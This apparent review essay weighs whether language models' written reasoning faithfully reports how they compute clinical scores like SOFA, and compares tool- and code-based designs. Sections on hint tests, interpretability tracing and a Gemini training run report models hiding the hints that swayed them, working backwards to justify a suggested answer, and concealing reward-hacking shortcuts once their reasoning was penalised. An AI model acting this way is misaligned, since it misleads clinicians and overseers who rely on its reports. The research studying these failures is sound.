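Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, ran this test on 14 models and four sets of medical exam questions. They cut the steps short, deleted one, changed a number, swapped two steps or inserted an irrelevant sentence, and had the model continue from there. The median change in accuracy was about zero, and for 11 of the 14 models accuracy changed by at most 1.6 percentage points. Nine open models also answered without writing any steps, and answering directly had a median advantage of 0.4 points.

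Accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change, if about as many go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Qwen2.5-14B changed 17% of its answers when Xu and colleagues cut its written steps short, but only 1% when they inserted an irrelevant sentence, so the steps had some effect on its answers. The model could rewrite the missing steps before answering, so the test may understate how much it relied on them.

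Xu and colleagues also edited the questions, in one case changing "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness". Llama 3.1 8B still discussed the acute form in its steps and chose the same drug. Across 11 models, the steps didn't mention the edit and the answer stayed the same in 73% of cases. Keeping the answer was usually reasonable, because two clinicians agreed that almost none of the edits they checked clearly changed the correct option. Not mentioning the edit is stronger evidence that a model overlooked it, but a model could have taken a changed detail, such as the patient's age, into account without writing it down.

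A model can often recognise the right drug from an exam question, so the written steps may add nothing, but it is much less likely to recognise a clinical score such as a SOFA total from a patient record.

The forced test in the sepsis study, where a model continues from correct earlier steps, gives some evidence on this.

| Second day's SOFA total, percentage of records | Llama 8B | Me-LLaMA 8B | DeepSeek | Llama 70B | Qwen3.6-27B | Fine-tuned 8B |
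|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own steps: total matches the record | 11.7 | 8.8 | 5.9 | 17.6 | 21.9 | 20.3 |
| Supplied steps: total follows from them | 87.5 | 99.2 | 55.0 | 98.4 | 99.8 | 100.0 |

The written steps affect the total in every model except perhaps DeepSeek, because totals computed without them could not have matched the supplied subscores this often. But the second day's measurements lie in the future and aren't in the prompt, so the models had to rely on the written steps for them. On the first day, the whole record is in the prompt, and a model could compute the total from it without using its own steps. The forced results that Staniek and colleagues report don't cover that case.

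A better test would change one subscore at a time. If the evaluators changed the man's renal subscore from 4 to 0 in the text, a model that adds its written subscores would report 5 instead of 9. A model that still reported 9 might be ignoring the steps, or it might have checked the urine output in the record again. Removing the record from the prompt would distinguish between these explanations.

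### Removing the findings that the steps cite

Researchers can also delete a finding from the question and see whether the answer changes. This tests whether the answer depends on the evidence the steps cite, but not whether it depends on the steps.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) tested six models on 150 medical exam questions. Each model named the main clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers removed them one at a time. The answer changed for only 23% of the concepts (21% for correct answers and 40% for wrong ones).

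These numbers are weak evidence that the explanations were unfaithful. An exam case usually contains several findings that point to the same diagnosis, so a model can use all of them and still give the same answer when one is missing. This could also explain the lower figure for correct answers, since easy questions tend to have the most overlapping findings.

Some of the changes may also have been random. When Bolla and colleagues asked the same question ten times, the model OpenBioLLM gave the same answer in only 73% of runs. Its answer changed after 28% of the removals, so the removals may have had almost no effect.

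*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 100 questions, the model copied a phrase from the question to support each step, and the researchers blacked out one phrase at a time. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

Average accuracy fell by 1 to 5 percentage points after Afolabi and colleagues removed the evidence. They add that the removals helped more often than they harmed, which is true of their rates but not of the number of answers. The rate of improvement is the share of initially wrong answers that became correct. ChatGPT-5 got only 8 of the 100 questions wrong at first, so correcting a few of them produces a high rate.

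Clinical scores would make this test much more precise than exam questions do, because the scoring rule determines how each edit should change the answer. With an exam question, researchers have to guess how a faithful model would respond. Lowering the man's platelet count from 310 to 90, for example, should raise his coagulation subscore from 0 to 2, add 2 points to the total and change nothing else.

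### Planting a hint

A third kind of test adds a cue to the prompt and checks whether the answer shifts towards the cue and whether the written steps mention it. If the answer shifts but the steps don't mention the cue, they have left out something that influenced the result. This is the clearest evidence of unfaithfulness that researchers can get without looking inside the model.

Afolabi and colleagues added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" to their 100 questions. When the hint was wrong, the models chose the hinted option in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its answers, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did.

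An explanation is unfaithful if it presents the hinted option as the result of medical reasoning when the model took it from the hint. Following the hint isn't in itself unfaithful, because a model might reasonably believe a user who states the answer. A search for certain phrases determined whether an answer counted as mentioning the hint. The search could have missed subtle mentions, but it is unlikely to have missed enough to explain the near-zero rate of mentions.

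The best-known study of this kind is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. It used six types of hint, including a remark from the user and an answer hidden in the question's formatting. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The study examined the models' full written reasoning rather than short explanations like those in the medical study.

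Hint tests can't show that a model's written steps are faithful. A model that always mentions hints may still leave out other influences, and a cue that has no effect can't test whether the model reports what influenced it. Afolabi and colleagues also put the correct answer in position B in every worked example, but this barely affected the models, so there was little influence for their explanations to mention.

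In a patient record, the natural hint is a score that someone has already written down. Suppose the man's second-day record contains the note "SOFA 5". If a model still gives the correct score of 9, the note did not change its answer. A model that gives 5 and cites the note has the wrong score but a faithful explanation. The dangerous answer is a 5 with steps altered to match, such as a urine output of 1,150 ml instead of 150. None of the studies of clinical scores discussed here includes this test, though researchers could build it by adding one line to each existing record.

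### Tracing activity inside the network

Changing the text can show what affects an answer, but researchers have to examine the network's internal activity to learn how it computes that answer.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a substitute for parts of the network out of "features", patterns of activity that each correspond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. They traced which features influenced which others, then checked the result by suppressing or activating features in the original model.

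One of their examples is 36 + 59. The model worked on it along parallel paths:

- One path estimated the rough size of the sum, somewhere around 90.
- Another looked only at the last digits. It had in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.
- Together, the rough size and the last digit gave 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. This explanation is plausible and the method gives the correct answer, but the model didn't compute the answer that way. It presumably learned to explain addition from texts written by people, and learned to do addition separately, in whatever way made its predictions more accurate.

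A model's written steps can be faithful at one level of detail but omit or misreport a finer one, such as how it handled the digits in a sum. How the model handled the digits hardly matters for a clinical score. If it writes "2 + 1 + 2 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 9", the reader needs to know that it added those six numbers, not how it did so.

In another, more worrying example, the researchers asked the model to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5, and told it that they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model couldn't easily calculate the cosine, but it wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. The tracing showed that it had found 0.8 by working backwards from the suggested answer. A model that adjusts a urine output to fit a score in the notes would be working backwards in the same way.

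Of these methods, only tracing can confirm that written steps match the computation, but it is slow and incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Those prompts were short, whereas a day's record in intensive care takes thousands of tokens.

### When training penalises the written reasoning

Training can make the written steps a less faithful report of the computation. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any product, in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way of earning a high score in training without doing the task as intended.

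According to Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), language associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% reflects the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

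In a comparable run, the grading process had no access to the model's reasoning, so the penalty couldn't depend on it. The model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. Penalizing the reasoning is therefore probably what made the model stop mentioning them in the other run.

A developer of clinical software could make the same mistake. If a model writes "no bilirubin result, so I assume it is normal" and the developer trains it to avoid such sentences because they look careless, the model may keep making the assumption but stop mentioning it. The reader would then not know to check the bilirubin.

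### When a sum is too long to do without writing

There is an argument that long calculations are safer in this respect than exam questions, because the model can't do them without its written steps. It depends on how the network produces a token:

1. The network consists of a fixed number of layers, and each performs its part of the calculation on the results of the layers below.
2. For any one token, the number of operations that can build on each other is therefore limited.
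3. A calculation that needs more of them has to be split up. The model writes down an intermediate result, which re-enters the network at the first layer as part of the text.
4. If a model without code gets such a calculation right, its answer must have passed through the written results.

In principle, a language model could compute a whole SAPS II score in a single pass through the network. The sepsis study's version adds points for 13 variables. Adding these numbers in pairs leaves 7 numbers, then 4, then 2, then 1, so the sum takes four rounds, and Llama 8B has 32 layers. Looking up the points should add few layers, because no lookup depends on the result of another.

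In the sepsis study's format, a model writes the points for each variable and then the total, without a running sum. The table shows how often the total equaled the sum of the written points, compared with SOFA's six subscores on the first day.

| Percentage of records | Llama 8B | Me-LLaMA 8B | DeepSeek | Llama 70B | Qwen3.6-27B | Fine-tuned 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOFA, 6 parts | 54.3 | 77.7 | 16.5 | 89.3 | 80.0 | 100.0 |
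| SAPS II, 13 parts | 53.2 | 59.7 | 1.3 | 32.2 | 22.2 | 100.0 |

Thirteen parts seem too many for Qwen and Llama 70B to add without writing partial sums. Answers that the grading software couldn't read also count as failures, but they can't explain much of Qwen's result, because the risk of death it gave followed from its own logit in 95% of records. The fine-tuned model, with only 8 billion parameters, added all 13 numbers at once in every record, so whether a sum is too long depends partly on the model's training.

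At least one small model can add as many numbers as a SAPS II score requires without writing intermediate steps, so we can't be sure that a model calculated its total from the points it wrote down. This weakens the argument that the written steps report how models calculate clinical scores, and the argument will get weaker as models get better at calculating without writing.

Even when a model has to calculate the total from the subscores it has written, those subscores may not depend on the patient's record. A model may write "because the minimum platelet count is 235, the coagulation SOFA is 0" when it would have written 0 for almost any patient, since 0 is the most common value.

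Asking a model for the answer without the written steps tests whether it needs them. Staniek and colleagues did something close to this when they trained a version of their best forecasting model to output only the next day's sepsis label. It reached an F1 of 0.277, compared with 0.309 for the version that wrote out the SOFA calculation. XGBoost, a standard prediction method that doesn't use language, reached up to 0.332. Models can therefore make this forecast about as well without the written calculation, so the steps may contribute little to the label. The same experiment on a current SOFA total, where the answer is an exact number, would be a better test of calculation.

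### Steps that a clinician can check

Clinicians may not need the written steps to report how the model actually computed the score. If every value matches the record, every subscore matches the rule table and the subscores add up to the total, then the total is right, however the model found it. Readers check a mathematical proof in the same way, without asking how its author found it.

Xu and colleagues call steps "decorative" if they don't cause the answer, and distinguish them from steps that misdescribe what did cause it. They note that decorative steps may still help a reader check the answer.

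The steps that models get wrong most often also take the most work to check. A clinician can check the addition in a few seconds, and can confirm just as quickly that a platelet count of 310 is in the record. To confirm that it is the lowest of the day, they have to look at all the day's counts. A urine total of 150 ml takes even more work, because they have to find the separate entries and add them up.

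More detailed steps would make the score easier to check. A model could give the time of each worst value and list the amounts that make up the urine total, for example 60 + 50 + 40 = 150. The clinician could then compare the list with the chart and notice a missing entry. The template in the sepsis study gives only the results, so its steps are less useful for checking, even when they are all correct.

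Someone also has to do the checking, and convincing steps may discourage it. Readers who can't check an answer have little besides the steps to judge it by. Afolabi and colleagues asked five physicians and ten laypeople to rate the three models' replies to 30 medical questions from the public. The physicians' ratings of accuracy and completeness differed clearly between the models, but the laypeople found all three about equally trustworthy.

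The main objection to settling for checkable steps is that they don't predict the next error. Bolla and colleagues compare an unfaithful model to a student who has memorised that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The student does well until a diagnosis depends on a subtle ECG finding.

Suppose a model gives every patient 0 liver points regardless of the record, and writes a bilirubin value that fits that score. On a ward where nobody has liver trouble, its steps could pass every check for weeks. Then a patient arrives with a bilirubin of 7, and the model wrongly gives 0 again. If the written steps had reported how the model chose its scores, weeks of correct steps would have been good evidence that it could score this patient too.

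Faithful errors are also easier to fix. If a model writes that a bilirubin of 2.5 scores 1 point because the cutoff is 3.0, and it did use that cutoff, it will probably make the same mistake for the next patient with that value. A developer can supply the right table and expect the mistake to stop. If the model didn't use the cutoff it stated, correcting the cutoff may change only the explanation.

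Whether the written steps report the computation matters less when someone checks more of the answers. A clinician who compares every step with the record would catch a wrong liver subscore without needing to predict it. One who checks the first fifty patients and trusts the rest is relying on the model to keep working in the same way, which correct steps alone don't guarantee.

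## Leaving the calculation to code

If ordinary software calculates the score, it matters less whether a model's written steps are faithful, because the program and its inputs fully determine the result and anyone can rerun the calculation. But the inputs can still be wrong. If a model misreads a urine output of 150 ml as 1,150 ml, the program returns 0 renal points every time it runs.

Researchers have split the work between models and code in several ways. The table lists them in order of how much the model still does.

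| Design | The model's job for each patient | Errors this mostly removes | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes and runs its own program | recall the rule, find the inputs, write the code | arithmetic | wrong rule, wrong inputs, faulty code |
| The model calls a ready-made calculator | choose the calculator, find the inputs | arithmetic, misremembered rules | wrong calculator, wrong inputs, faults in the calculator |
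| The model fills in a calculator's fields | find the inputs | arithmetic, misremembered rules, wrong choice of calculator | wrong inputs, faults in the calculator |
| No language model | none | all errors by a model | missing or faulty measurements, findings that exist only in free text |

### Python with and without the formula

In MedRaC, the system built by Wang and colleagues, software compares the question with a library of formulas and adds the closest match to the prompt. The model then extracts the patient's values and writes a short Python program, which the software runs. The model needs no extra training.

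The team also tested each half of the system alone. The table compares Llama 3.1 8B's error counts on the same 940 cases, starting with written steps alone.

| Kind of error | Written steps | Python only | Lookup only | Both (MedRaC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or invented formula | 757 | 776 | 211 | 170 |
| Arithmetic | 426 | 91 | 318 | 74 |
| Missing input | 308 | 430 | 142 | 131 |
| Unit conversion | 204 | 181 | 107 | 83 |
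| Wrong value extracted | 301 | 416 | 213 | 237 |
| Clinical misinterpretation | 305 | 318 | 238 | 223 |

Python alone removed nearly 80% of the arithmetic errors but none of the formula errors, because a model that starts with the wrong formula writes it into the program. The lookup removed most of the formula errors. Even with both, the model extracted wrong values and misjudged clinical findings about three-quarters as often as before. A Python interpreter does arithmetic correctly, so the 74 remaining arithmetic errors presumably come from faulty expressions in the programs or mistakes by the automatic grader.

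In another experiment, accuracy was 64.7% for the full system, 53.1% without Python and 25.6% without the formula lookup. Zhong and colleagues attribute the 64.7% to Llama 3.1 8B, but it matches GPT-4o-mini's results exactly (608 of 940 cases), while Llama's come to 56.2%. With written steps and no tools, GPT-4o-mini got 30.7% right, so Python without the formula lookup seems to have been slightly worse than no tools.

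### Where a worked example did better

The next table gives MedRaC's accuracy by model and question type, using the team's four-step grading. "Example" means written steps plus one worked example for the same calculator.

| Percentage correct | Point scores: steps | Point scores: example | Point scores: MedRaC | Equations: steps | Equations: example | Equations: MedRaC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
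| Phi-4-mini | 5.0 | 12.1 | 35.1 | 2.2 | 16.5 | 68.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8 | 25.1 | 31.3 | 8.3 | 21.0 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.7 | 49.9 | 45.7 | 25.8 | 59.6 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.5 | 58.7 | 46.6 | 38.1 | 62.9 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 26.6 | 60.8 | 50.4 | 43.4 | 67.1 | 78.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.9 | 52.8 | 50.4 | 34.6 | 49.6 | 72.7 |
| GPT-4o | 43.1 | 62.2 | 51.0 | 43.9 | 54.2 | 64.4 |

On equations, MedRaC gave the best results with all seven models and greatly narrowed the gaps between them. Phi-4-mini, the weakest when using written steps alone, overtook GPT-4o. An eighth model, Llama 3.2 3B, couldn't use the system because the code it wrote wouldn't run.

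On point scores, a single worked example beat MedRaC for five of the seven models, by 11 percentage points for GPT-4o and 12 for Qwen3-8B. These results are more relevant here than the other half of the table because SOFA and SAPS II are point scores. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models have already learned more of the rules, and that the example shows how to turn a patient's note into points. The second reason seems more important. The HEART rule gives 2 points for a highly suspicious history, but an example shows what such a history looks like. Python adds little because summing a few small numbers is easy.

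A system could use both. None of the methods in this comparison did, so the results don't show that looking up the rule is a bad idea for point scores.

Newer models need less help to write a correct program. Anthropic tested its Claude 4.5 models on MedCalc-Bench with Python, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 61.3%. Zhong and colleagues quote a score of 86.2% for the later Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also wrote and ran its own code. Some of the difference may come from a corrected answer key.

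### Calling a ready-made calculator

A ready-made calculator contains the rule, so the model doesn't have to recall it. Krohn-Grimberghe argues that MedCalc-Bench should therefore test how well models extract inputs and choose calculators and unit converters, instead of how well they recall formulas.

Goodell and colleagues compared this design with others in *Large language model agents can use tools to perform clinical calculations* (2025). Across 10,000 trials, they gave models retrieved reference text, a code interpreter, or a set of calculators made for the tasks. The calculators helped most, cutting the share of wrong answers from 88% to 16% for Llama-based models and from 64% to 4.8% for GPT-based ones. The size of the improvement depends on the starting error rate, however. In the team's earlier test of ChatGPT on 48 tasks, only about a third of the answers were wrong.

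A review, *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* (2026), concludes from this result that, in general, validated tools should compute, while language models should "route, explain, and contextualize". *AgentMD* (2025) describes a system that used published research to write its own library of 2,164 calculators. With this library it answered 87.7% of risk questions correctly, compared with 40.9% for GPT-4 alone. Validation matters because up to about 300 of the calculators could be faulty, given their accuracy of over 85% in quality checks.

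In *LABFACTORY* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), an AI also built the calculators. Claude Opus 5 produced the complete system from a written brief in about 12 hours, with executable rules for 55 calculators, unit conversion and rounding. To answer a question, a language model identifies the calculation, extracts each input with the words that support it, and calls the calculator. If a unit or value looks implausible, the software has the model extract it again.

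A judge model accepted 94.5% of the system's 1,100 answers, and 87.6% matched the reference exactly. Exact matches also pass MedCalc-Bench's usual rule, so accuracy under that rule should be at least 87.6%. But Wu and colleagues report only builds that beat a preset bar, here 85%, so the result doesn't show how often such a build succeeds. The builder could also download public data, and the team didn't rule out that the data included the test cases.

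### Choosing and chaining calculators

Most of these tests name the calculator in the question, but some questions in *MedCalc-Pro* give only a goal, such as assessing a patient's risk of stroke and bleeding, and require several calculators. In others, one calculator needs the result of another, as when SOFA uses the Glasgow Coma Scale score.

The table shows how often four systems gave the correct final score. All used the same model, gpt-oss-120b. ReAct is a general method in which a model alternates between reasoning and calling tools, and MeNTi is an earlier system for medical calculators.

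| Percentage correct | One named calculator | Several calculators | Nested calculators |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeNTi | 58.4 | 15.6 | 61.3 |
| MedRaC | 75.4 | 13.7 | 0.0 |
| ReAct | 55.1 | 37.6 | 11.7 |
| *MedCalc-Pro*'s own system | 80.2 | 59.5 | 75.8 |

MedRaC failed on all the nested cases because its lookup never found a valid formula. In the original study, the lookup almost always found the right formula, even in a library of 785, but those questions named the calculator. ReAct got 77% of the inner scores right but rarely turned them into a correct outer score. There are only 62 nested cases, so small differences in that column mean little.

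When the question named the calculator, nearly all the errors made by *MedCalc-Pro*'s own system were in the inputs. When a case needed several calculators, the system made 1,120 errors, of which 883 came from failing to find a calculator, choosing the wrong one or choosing too many. These counts suggest that the main bottleneck was choosing calculators, although *MedCalc-Pro* describes it as extraction.

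People also make mistakes when choosing calculators. *Humans and Large Language Models in Clinical Decision Support* (Wan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people and models chose the right calculator for a clinical situation. On 100 multiple-choice questions, two human annotators averaged 79.5%, and the best model at the time, OpenAI's o1, scored 66%. Current models may do better. A hospital that only wants a daily SOFA score doesn't have this problem, because it has already chosen the calculator.

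Getting the inputs right is still difficult when the calculator is known. *MedCalc-Pro*'s system gave the right score 69% of the time for calculators with up to three inputs, 54% for those with four to seven, and 43% for those with more than seven, which include SOFA and SAPS II.

### Filling in the fields

Zhong and colleagues give the model less to do. In their system, GPT-5.5 writes each calculator once, before any patient's note arrives. Software first looks up the rule on sites such as MDCalc. GPT-5.5 then turns the rule into a Python function, and the software tests the function on eight training cases. If an answer is wrong, GPT-5.5 receives the expected and actual results and revises the code, up to four times.

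A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then reads each note and fills in the calculator's fields, which have fixed units and permitted values. The function calculates the score from those fields. Because the model that reads the notes is small, a hospital could run it on its own computers without sending notes elsewhere.

| How Qwen3-8B worked on the 1,100 cases | Percentage correct |
|---|---|
| Written steps | 31.6 |
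| Written steps with a worked example | 62.7 |
| Fine-tuned, no calculator | 69.5 |
| Filling in fields, not fine-tuned | 83.7 |
| Filling in fields, fine-tuned | 86.7 |

Adding the calculators to the fine-tuned model raised accuracy by 17 percentage points. Fine-tuning the model that fills in the fields added only 3 points. Removing the field definitions and worked examples from its prompt lowered accuracy by 7.6 points, which again suggests that examples help a model interpret notes even when code does the calculation.

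The final accuracy is almost the same as the 86.2% that Claude Sonnet 4.6 reaches by writing its own Python code, so the advantages of this design over a frontier model are mainly lower cost and easier inspection. A reviewer can check the 55 functions once, but would have to check a new program for every patient if the model wrote its own code.

The functions need checking. When GPT-5.5 wrote them without looking up the rules or testing the code, they gave the right answer in only 74.5% of cases, even with the correct inputs. When it did both, the figure rose to 94.9%.

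Zhong and colleagues attribute 80 of the system's 146 wrong answers to extraction and 66 to the generated calculators. The figure of 66 looks slightly too high, because the calculators failed in only about 56 cases when given the correct inputs. Perhaps some extracted values counted as correct but were in a form the code couldn't handle.

One extraction error involved a 47-year-old man with chest pain. His note mentioned atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, which the benchmark counts as evidence of high cholesterol. The model didn't count it, so the calculator received two risk factors instead of three and returned a HEART score of 4 instead of 5. Both scores mean moderate risk, so the error didn't change his category.

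In another case, the model extracted everything correctly, but the calculator made an error converting a dose of hydrocortisone to the equivalent dose of another steroid, dexamethasone. The code looked for the word "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone". Since the longer word contains the shorter one, it treated the drug as cortisone and returned 4.89 mg instead of 6.03 mg. The eight test cases hadn't exposed the error.

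The cortisone fault affects every patient on hydrocortisone, but swapping two lines of code fixes it for all of them. The missed cholesterol is harder to fix, because the next note may imply a diagnosis in a different way. Fixing every calculator fault but none of the 80 extraction errors would bring accuracy to about 92.7%.

Zhong and colleagues tested the extraction model on new notes, but only for calculators included in its training.

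### Scoring SOFA without a language model

Intensive care records store nearly everything SOFA needs as labeled, timestamped numbers, so ordinary software can read them directly. Helleberg and colleagues developed a scoring algorithm on 613 admissions to one Stockholm intensive care unit. They compared its scores with those of experienced specialists on 300 randomly chosen days from other admissions. Two specialists scored each day independently, and a third settled any disagreements.

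Agreement between the algorithm's scores and the specialists' final scores was 0.99, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.98 between the two specialists. The algorithm's scores were 0.03 points lower on average and usually within about 1 point of the specialists' final scores. Agreement was lowest for the nervous system subscore, at 0.95, and was 1.00 for the coagulation and renal subscores.

The algorithm could calculate a full score on only 250 of the 300 days (83.3%) because the others had missing values, and the agreement figure covers only those 250. The specialists followed the same published scoring recommendations as the programmers, so the result shows that code can apply an agreed rule as consistently as senior doctors can, but not that the rule is right for every patient. Nobody has yet tested this algorithm in another health system.

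Most of the difficulty was in cleaning the data. Staff sometimes label venous blood samples as arterial, which makes the patient's oxygen look dangerously low, and flushing a pressure line produces false blood pressure readings. The team trained machine-learning models to remove such errors, because fixed limits can't reliably separate a false reading from a real extreme in a very ill patient. These models work on numbers, not text, and ordinary code still applied the scoring rule.

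An ordinary program can calculate a SOFA score from a complete, structured record without a language model. In the sepsis study, such a program had calculated every reference score before the models tried to reproduce them. A language model is useful when an input exists only in words, such as the history in a HEART score, new confusion in CURB-65, or a diagnosis in a letter from another hospital. It can also help programmers write the scoring code, provided someone tests the result.

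### The case for training models on the rules

One alternative to calculators is to train the model to calculate. In *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env*, Mao, Ding and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Their software picked a calculator, generated random patient values and computed the answer. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct result, or one within 1% for equations, and 0 otherwise.

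On the team's own test, accuracy rose from 25.4% to 40.8% for a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, and from 13.1% to 15.6% for one with 7 billion. The test cases came from the same generator, which lists the inputs neatly. Errors on such cases probably come more often from the rule or the arithmetic, which a calculator handles, than from misreading the inputs. Mao and colleagues found that unit conversion and rules with several conditions remained difficult.

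Staniek and colleagues make a different argument for training. They argue that following medical rules and their exceptions "goes beyond the deterministic application of guideline rules and requires associative learning". A program applies only the exceptions that someone has written into it, but a model might learn to recognise related cases that aren't on any list, as a doctor does.

The experiment with exceptions doesn't establish this. The program that produced the reference answers already applied all five exceptions, so the fine-tuned model could at best match it. Each exception takes a few lines of code and a list of diagnosis codes. A program that read only the first letter of each code could also have passed the test with unfamiliar codes.

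Programmers can also write down exceptions that depend on a patient's treatment. Sedatives make patients unresponsive, which makes their coma scale scores misleading. Helleberg and colleagues' algorithm therefore ignores scores recorded during sedation and uses the last one from before the patient was sedated and put on a ventilator. It accepts new scores 24 hours after the sedation stops. The team acknowledges that some drugs may act for longer, but a trained model would need its own way to handle that.

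Code is also easier to change. A programmer can switch to the SOFA-2 bilirubin thresholds by editing one row of a table. To make the same change to their model, Staniek and colleagues would have to generate new training examples, repeat about 60 hours of training, and check that the model no longer used the old thresholds.

Free text is a stronger reason to use a language model. No list of codes will cover every way of writing that a patient has had liver disease for years, but a language model can recognise many of them. However, the records in the sepsis study were lists of measurements and diagnosis codes, so the study didn't test this ability.

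The model can also recognise liver disease in a note without calculating the score. It can mark a chronic liver disease field "yes", "no" or "unknown", as in Vera Zúñiga's bounds algorithm, and the code then applies the exception. Training can still improve how the model fills in such fields, as it did by 3 percentage points for Zhong and colleagues' system.

The code would still miss some exceptions. For example, a note might say that a patient's platelets have been around 40 since childhood. That count would normally score 3 points for coagulation, even though it hasn't changed. A language model could flag the sentence, but it can't learn the right subscore from training examples if the scoring rule doesn't cover such patients. Doctors would first have to decide how to score them, and a programmer could then add that to the code.

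## When a computed score is reliable enough to act on

Every way of producing a clinical score makes errors, so a doctor has to decide whether a language model's total is good enough to act on. The case for relying on it has four premises:

1. Someone has measured the model's accuracy on cases like this one.
2. The model errs no more than whatever would otherwise produce the score.
3. If the model errs, somebody has a good chance of noticing.
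4. Its errors don't cluster where they would change the patient's treatment.

Strength in one premise can partly make up for weakness in another. For example, a model that made far fewer errors than doctors do might be worth using even if its remaining errors were hard to spot. Measured accuracy is the hardest premise to do without, because the other three are guesswork if accuracy is unknown.

### Cases like this one

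The fine-tuned model in the sepsis study got 98% of first-day SOFA totals right, but only for patients from the database it was trained on. A hospital whose records use different units or have different gaps can't assume the same accuracy. There is no comparable figure for frontier models calculating totals in text from a raw record.

Ordinary software has this problem too. Harrison and colleagues compared an early automatic SOFA calculator with a human scorer on 94 patients, and 20% of the totals differed by more than 2 points. After they corrected the program and tested it on 268 new patients, 12% of the totals still differed by that much. When they used the program in a live display, it gave some patients on ventilators too few respiratory points, although the first round of testing had already shown problems with ventilators.

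A hospital can test a model on its own cases before relying on it. If the true error rate were 1%, the model would score 300 cases without a mistake only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So 300 local cases with no errors are fairly strong evidence that the rate is below 1%. The result applies only to the model, prompt and kind of record tested, so a new version of the model would need a new test.

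### How often people get scores wrong

In *Reliability and accuracy of Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) scoring* (2005), 20 intensive care physicians each scored 15 patient cases, and two experts agreed on the right answers. The physicians' totals were right 53% of the time. The average error was 0.82 points across all totals, or about 1.7 points across the wrong ones. Common causes of error were inattention, faulty arithmetic and misread rules.

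APACHE II is harder to calculate because it adds points for 12 physiological measurements, age and chronic illness. Booth, Short and colleagues gave 56 trained clinical trial staff up to three cases each in *Application of a population-based severity scoring system to individual patients* (2005). Each case had several pages of charts and about two days of laboratory results. *Reliability and accuracy of practitioner-calculated Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation II* (2010) reports a similar exercise with 35 physicians and other practitioners.

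Early warning scores are simpler. Several times a day, ward staff add up points for a few vital signs to catch patients who are getting worse. Clifton, Clifton and colleagues (2015), in *'Errors' and omissions in paper-based early warning scores*, rechecked 16,795 sets of readings from 200 surgical patients in Oxford. *A Protocolised Once a Day Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS) Measurement* describes a similar check of nurses' charts.

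| Score | Who calculated it | Wrong totals |
|---|---|---|
| SOFA | intensive care physicians | 47% |
| APACHE II | trained trial staff | 86% |
| APACHE II | critical care practitioners | nearly 85% |
| Early warning score, complete sets | ward staff | 16% |
| MEWS, recorded scores | ward nurses | 20% |

People have trouble with the same things as models. In APACHE II, the points for creatinine double if the patient has acute kidney failure, and Booth's scorers left out the doubling on 64 of the 72 sheets that needed it. In *SwissScoring*, 345 staff from Swiss intensive care units each scored one case using SAPS II, and their totals were 5.7 points too high on average, whatever their profession or experience.

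The physicians' 53% is not comparable with Qwen's 44% or the fine-tuned model's 98% because the tests differ too much. Two experts set the standard for the physicians, while the models had to match the output of a program with its own defaults and shortcuts.

People agree much better when they prepare in a comparable way. The two specialists who scored SOFA for Helleberg and colleagues first practised on ten pilot cases, and their intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement. In *Real-world inter-observer variability of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score* (Pérez-Torres, Merino-García and colleagues, 2023), six doctors at a Spanish hospital scored 102 patients from their ordinary records, with an ICC of 0.83. Agreement was 0.94 for the liver but only 0.42 for the nervous system.

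Some of that disagreement comes from the rule. Pérez-Torres and colleagues describe a patient with an oxygen ratio of 190 who is on a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body. Doctors who follow the table strictly give 3 points, while others give 4 because a patient who needs such a machine has severe lung failure. A model can't be more accurate than people on a case like this until someone decides which score is right.

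The second premise also depends on what the hospital would do without the model. If it already has a program like Helleberg's, a language model has to match that program, and nobody seems to have shown that one does. If the alternative is a busy doctor adding up points by hand, the standard is much lower. Saner and colleagues note that many units still don't calculate SOFA routinely, so in some the alternative may be no score at all.

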